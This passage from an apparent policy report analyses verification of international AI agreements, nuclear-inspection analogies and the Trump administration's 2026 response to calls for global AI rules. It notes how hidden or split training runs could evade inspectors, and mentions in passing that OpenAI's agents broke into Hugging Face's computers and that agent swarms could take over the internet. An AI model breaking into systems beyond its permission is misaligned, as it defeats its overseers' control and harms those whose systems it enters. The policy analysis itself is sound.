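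The most complete survey of verification methods is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. However, some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues thought it needed significant research progress before states could rely on it.

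In 2025, inspectors could have found big data centers and could probably have checked declared training runs if the developer cooperated, but they would have needed better hardware to be confident about the rest. In their July 2026 statement, the employees still described the tools for a coordinated slowdown as missing.

### Verification: what inspectors would struggle to find

Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to control. A researcher may need only a modest number of chips to find a better way to train models, and she can carry the idea in her head. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, so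 the parties would have to keep lowering any limit on computing.

Smaller runs are also hard to detect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. With cooling, that many chips draw about 3 megawatts, as much as a factory or a large hospital might use. The run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, even though V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out.

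Aaron Scher and colleagues dealt with this by setting much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone hiding a smaller cluster could do little with it alone. But a rule this strict would affect universities and thousands of ordinary companies. The draft would also prohibit some research, and enforcing that would require governments to monitor what scientists work on. Many people who support data center inspections would reasonably object to that monitoring.

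A government could also build a secret site. A large one would need a power supply, a construction crew and tens of thousands of chips, any of which intelligence agencies might notice. A smaller site under an existing factory would be much harder to find. Developers can also split a training run among several sites, although slow connections between the sites make training less efficient.

Permitted work is also becoming harder to tell from forbidden work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which from the outside looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Inspectors who relied on the pattern of traffic between chips might mistake training for serving customers.

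Verification is still useful despite these gaps. In the game above, compliance was worthwhile even when the chance of detection was well below 100%. But the gaps could grow as training becomes more efficient, so a system that would catch most cheaters in its first year might catch few in its fifth.

### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection holds

The usual model for AI inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure samples, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's accounts. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a bomb.

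The comparison with nuclear controls holds best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are scarce and difficult to make, and inspectors can count them. Nuclear material is also hard to account for in full, as chip-hours are. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, so inspectors do not rely on the accounts alone.

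The IAEA's history also shows the danger of inspecting only declared sites. Until 1991, its inspectors regularly visited such sites in Iraq and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would have the same weakness as the earlier inspections.

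The comparison with nuclear material fails once a developer has finished training a model. If someone steals a container of plutonium, its owner no longer has it, and inspectors can search for it. But anyone with access to a model can copy it and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors would therefore have to act before or during training.

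Chips also leave less evidence than nuclear material. Enriching uranium releases particles that inspectors can wipe up with a cloth and analyze years later. A chip that did forbidden work last week looks the same as one that did not, unless the developer kept records or the chip has a built-in log.

The political bargain would be different too. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers do not have to. An AI agreement would need to start by inspecting the United States and China. The INF Treaty between Washington and Moscow is a better precedent for that. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored its gates, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This suggests that rivals can accept long-term inspections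 of their weapons factories. But missiles are much easier to detect than an AI training run.

### An institution to run it

A global framework would need an institution to update the thresholds, train the inspectors and decide what their findings mean. The September signatories had in mind one that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. National regulators would send it test results and incident reports, and its technical staff would compare them and warn its members.

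The UN already has two bodies that could supply parts of a global framework. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a report by an earlier UN advisory group. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries taking part. Neither body carries out inspections. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complained that scientists and diplomats were still working separately. They wanted a formal channel between the two before the following May, and a fund to help poorer countries take part.

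A new inspection agency would take much longer to set up. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. At that speed, an agency proposed in Bridgetown would open in mid-2030. Guterres's one-year deadline is more realistic for a set of principles than for a working inspection agency.

Governments could save time by starting with an existing network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, which the Paris signatories pointed to. Its members could agree on common tests while diplomats negotiated the rest of the framework. This would produce comparable results fairly soon, but the network has no right to enter a data center without the host country's consent.

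A global body would also have to satisfy members who want different things. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport ministry saw the main message from Bridgetown as a call to develop AI in a human-centered, well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly. A government with few chips may reasonably ask why it should help enforce limits that keep other countries ahead. Access to shared computing power could be part of the answer, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology.

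### Consequences for breach

The autumn's proposals were weakest on penalties. The September call includes none. The Paris signatories promised to comply strictly with standards set by national authorities and accepted that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They did not decide what would happen to a company that broke its promise, or to a government that allowed it to.

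In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement. A country could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty. Exclusion from a market as large as the European Union would hurt a company, but it could decide to give up those sales if it thought it was about to win the AI race. Exclusion also wouldn't affect a military laboratory that sells no products.

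Governments are harder to penalize. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. But the United States and China can each veto sanctions, so the council could not punish either of the two countries whose compliance matters most.

The parties would have to rely on measures they control themselves. They could agree in advance that if inspectors found a serious breach, the other members would stop supplying the offender with chips, chipmaking machines and repair parts. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be important because their companies make equipment and components that are hard to replace. Losing these supplies would punish a cheater and slow it down, giving the other side time to catch up. The threat would be weaker against China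 if it learned to make enough advanced chips for itself, and it would work against the United States only if those four governments were willing to cut off a country that helps defend them.

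## How the Trump administration responded

The White House is not known to have answered Ansari's letter or commented on it. But Trump and his officials said a lot about international AI rules that autumn and took some limited steps. On 22 September, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected global control of AI. Two days later he met Xi, and the White House then announced a dialogue on AI risks and an incident channel. The two governments had been planning AI talks since at least July, so none of the September letters prompted them.

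### The position before the letter

The administration had opposed global AI rules since its first weeks. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the other governments that too much regulation could kill the industry.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026, "We continue to push back against global AI governance." He said officials were doing so at the UN and the G7, among other places, and promised to defend American companies from foreign regulation (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

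Kratsios's international policy was mainly to have American companies sell their AI to partner countries. This can also spread American safeguards, since a country that uses American models gets whatever protections the developers built in. But the developers choose those protections, and Ansari wanted governments to agree on rules.

The government also had some of the expertise it would have needed to lead. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, and at the January hearing Jay Obernolte praised its report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, complained that the 2026 budget cut $325 million and 500 laboratory jobs from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the center and writes testing standards.

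### A testing framework that nobody could read

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office and took more than 16 months to issue a full replacement. His own order, signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was in effect a licensing system.

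The administration did not publish the framework. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted the public to see the standards, the requirements and how the process worked. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage and could enable regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

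Two Democratic senators raised the same concern in October, asking officials how much influence the industry had had on the framework, Gold reported. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The secrecy was also a problem for diplomacy, because American officials would have to show other governments the tests if they wanted them to adopt the same ones. China could hardly accept a standard it had not seen, and it could not judge whether Washington held American companies to it. Officials could share the framework privately with an ally such as Britain, but a global framework would need standards that most governments could read.

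### "Hoax"

On 13 September, the day before Gold's article appeared, Trump said during a visit to Ireland that the warnings about AI were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

Trump went much further on Monday, writing in a series of posts that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reported his argument that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Nothing in the known posts suggests he had read Gold's article or Ansari's letter.

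Later that day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him. That is a journalist's reading of his motives, but it fits Trump's posts, which grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

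Trump's behavior was less dismissive than his posts. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought the government should stop companies from doing some things with AI. His disagreement with Ansari was partly about who should stop them. A president who relies on his own judgment can act quickly, but his judgment does not bind Chinese developers, and any protection it provides ends when he leaves office.

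Over the weekend, Altman wrote that the companies would need the government's help "for international coordination", which was closer to what Ansari wanted. He had met Trump the previous week at a Republican convention in Dallas, but it is not known whether they discussed coordination.

### The speech to the United Nations

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly on Tuesday 22 September. Less than an hour earlier, Guterres had called for more oversight of AI, citing a new report by the UN's scientific panel that warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump answered that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

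Trump conceded that every major new technology brings challenges, but said that the people now warning about AI had also claimed that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. This seems to refer to a 2018 UN report, which described how quickly emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C and did not predict that everyone would die. A mistaken climate forecast would also not disprove that OpenAI's agents had gotten into Hugging Face's computers.

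Trump also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the government would watch AI through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He did not explain what the department would look for. At the January hearing, the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren had described a different job Trump gave the department in December 2025, suing states over their AI laws.

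The speech was the administration's clearest rejection of the kind of framework Ansari wanted, but it did not reject international leadership in general. In the same hall a year earlier, Trump had announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. So he was willing to lead other governments, and to promise verification, when AI was a tool for enforcing rules on something else.

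Other leaders wanted more oversight, though not all for the same reason. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted Macron as saying countries had to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a few private companies. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of racing without ethical boundaries. Amodei and Altman, who head two leading American AI companies, also went to the UN that week to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

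Trump also announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made it sound inferior. He meant AI in general, including the models people already use, not the far more capable systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. This could cause confusion, because an official who read that Congress wanted to ban superintelligence might reasonably ask whether the ban included AI software she already used.

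### The September meeting with Xi

Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by 21 July the two governments were planning formal talks for September, their first on AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent focused on a channel for communicating about incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

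At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that Xi, like Trump, had rebuffed recent calls from American technology executives to slow down.

The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted its three-sentence passage on AI. According to the passage, the two countries had established a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create a channel for SI incidents. China confirmed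 the channel on Saturday. CBS News reported that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel was a real result and one of the four aims of the Meeks letter, which Ansari had signed a week earlier. But the fact sheet was only one government's summary and did not describe a binding agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

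After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the equipment and cable route for their hotline, which was working by the end of August. Ten weeks after Trump's meeting with Xi, neither government was known to have said that the AI channel was open. A working hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

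According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway.

### A task force, and kinder words about guardrails

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax.

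Trump's choice of the director of national intelligence suggests that he saw AI mainly as a matter of national security. The director coordinates the spy agencies and does not normally negotiate with other governments. Those agencies could help verify an agreement, for instance by looking for hidden data centers, but only after someone else had negotiated it. The task force is not known to have proposed any international rules by early December.

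In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). This was a change from September. But on 19 November, the day he met Xi again, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

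These statements are compatible if a guardrail is something mild, such as a hotline or a voluntary test, and robust regulation means rules that can stop a company. In that case, Trump could accept an incident channel but would reject any framework with penalties. He has not defined either term, though, and may have been speaking to different audiences.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, which was hosting the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*.

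The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). In a fuller version of the quotation, he also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

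China's account was different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. It presented this as Xi's own proposal, did not mention military decisions, and quoted no reply from Trump about AI. It did describe a plan of action for the wider relationship as agreed, which makes the omission of a military AI agreement noticeable. Perhaps Xi and Trump agreed on it in conversation and China saw no need to publicize it. Or perhaps Bessent made a general remark by Xi sound more like a deal than it was.

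Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's wording leaves unclear how closely humans must be involved. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is involved in the decision, but may not have examined any of them. Bessent also gave two different rules. One requires human involvement in any military decision, which an automatic defense against incoming missiles might violate. The other bars AI from acting alone only in "major" actions. It would probably allow the same system, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as major.

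In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower and firmer agreement, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Negotiators could have started from that statement and extended it to other weapons.

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. So the administration was willing to discuss limits on military AI with many countries if the talks were slow and the agreement was nonbinding.

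Competition with China continued throughout. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the good relations on display in Shenzhen. The Jerusalem Post reported that the administration was also considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

### The case against a US-led framework

Trump's main objection was that limits would cost the United States its lead over China. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but its strength against limits on both countries depends on how those limits are written. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If both countries work at half speed, Chinese companies will need a year to reach the current American level, so the lead in time doubles. If both accept a fixed ceiling that American companies have already reached, Chinese companies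 will reach it in six months and the lead will be gone. Trump would therefore have good reason to prefer an agreement on pace to a permanent ceiling.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Many American companies are choosing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are cheaper and can perform nearly as well. The Jerusalem Post reported that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. American laboratories could lose customers to China even if Trump did nothing to slow them down. Altman made a different argument in September, writing that competitive pressure on the United States should not justify recklessness. Being first to build a system is little help if the danger is that its developer loses control of it.

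Sceptics in Washington doubted that China would keep its word. Their doubts are reasonable because there are gaps in verification, but some measures require less trust than others. The United States would be no worse off than before if China failed to use an incident channel, but it could lose a great deal if China secretly broke a pause. Doubts about compliance are therefore a good reason to start with reporting and tests, and to demand much better verification before agreeing to a pause.

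Trump appealed to sovereignty with the phrase "globalist scheme", and Kratsios made the argument more practical by promising to protect American companies from foreign rules. Many voters would not want an international body to decide what an American company may build. But Ansari asked the United States to lead, which would have let it draft the rules and refuse any it disliked. American companies can face foreign rules even if the United States refuses to take part. The European Union applies its AI law to any company that sells there, wherever the company is based. China had also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Beijing may offer those governments a set of rules if Washington does not.

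Trump and Kratsios also argued that regulation would hold back innovation, and the losses could be considerable. Technology stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September, partly because investors expected a slowdown to reduce demand for chips and data centers. Delaying a useful model also delays its benefits, for example in medicine. However, Amodei estimated that a swarm of AI agents that took over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No such takeover has happened, so his figure is a guess, but there were real break-ins in July. A framework that covered only frontier models would spare most companies, and companies could plan for a published standard more easily than for a sudden order to withdraw a model.

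One of Kratsios's reasons for regulating less also supports international standards. In January he complained that different laws in every state favor "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford the lawyers. Different laws in every country have the same effect. A small developer would be better off passing one test accepted in 30 countries than passing 30 tests. A common test only helps if it is reasonable, since a bad rule that applies everywhere is harder to escape than one that applies only in Colorado.

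David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suspected that the large companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied partly to the growing threat from open-source AI. When Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a test that costs millions of dollars is a small expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. Negotiators could address much of this problem by exempting smaller models and having governments, rather than the largest companies, set the tests. They would also have to do this in public. ARI and its co-signers had raised the same worry about the administration's own framework, which officials shared only with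 companies.

Sacks and Trump seem to disagree about what regulation would do. Trump said strong rules would drive the leading AI companies into bankruptcy, while Sacks thought the rules would entrench them. Either could happen, depending on the rules, but the same rules are unlikely to do both to one company.

### What lawmakers asked for and what happened

The administration did the most on the requests for a dialogue and a channel, which were the easiest to meet because it could create both without restricting any American company or asking Congress for a law. As of early December, nothing in writing limited what a developer in either country could build.

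| Request | Who asked | What officials announced | What they put in writing | What was not done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership toward a global framework | Ansari; Problem Solvers Caucus, for standards | Nothing; Trump rejected global control at the UN | Nothing known | No American initiative |
| Talks with Xi about AI | Van Hollen and colleagues | AI discussed in Washington and Shenzhen | White House fact sheet; Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks | Done, but no joint text on AI known |
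| Sustained dialogue with China | Meeks and colleagues | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | White House fact sheet, with an exchange due by November | No published agenda or results |
| Incident channel and incident reporting | Meeks and colleagues; Problem Solvers Caucus | A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet; confirmed by China | No public definition of an incident, duty to report or sign that the channel was open |
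| Formal agreement on frontier models | Van Hollen and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | No known negotiations on a text |
| Shared standards, testing and red lines | Meeks, Van Hollen and their colleagues; Problem Solvers Caucus, for standards and testing | Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" | Nothing known | No common tests or limits |
| Human control | Van Hollen and colleagues | Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions | Only Xi's general call for human control | No joint wording, definitions or checks |
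| Limits on the spread of AI to third parties | Meeks and colleagues | Bessent named this as a subject for talks in May | Nothing known | No joint measures |
| Talks between researchers | Meeks and colleagues | Nothing known | Nothing known | No program |
| Verification | Van Hollen and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | No inspections or agreed methods |
| A mutual pause, to consider | Van Hollen and colleagues | Both leaders rebuffed calls to slow down | Nothing | No pause |
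| Consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks | Problem Solvers Caucus | Nothing known from either summit | Nothing known | No agreed penalties |
| Answers about industry influence on the testing framework | Two Democratic senators | A voluntary framework, in June | The executive order, but not the framework | No public release of the framework |
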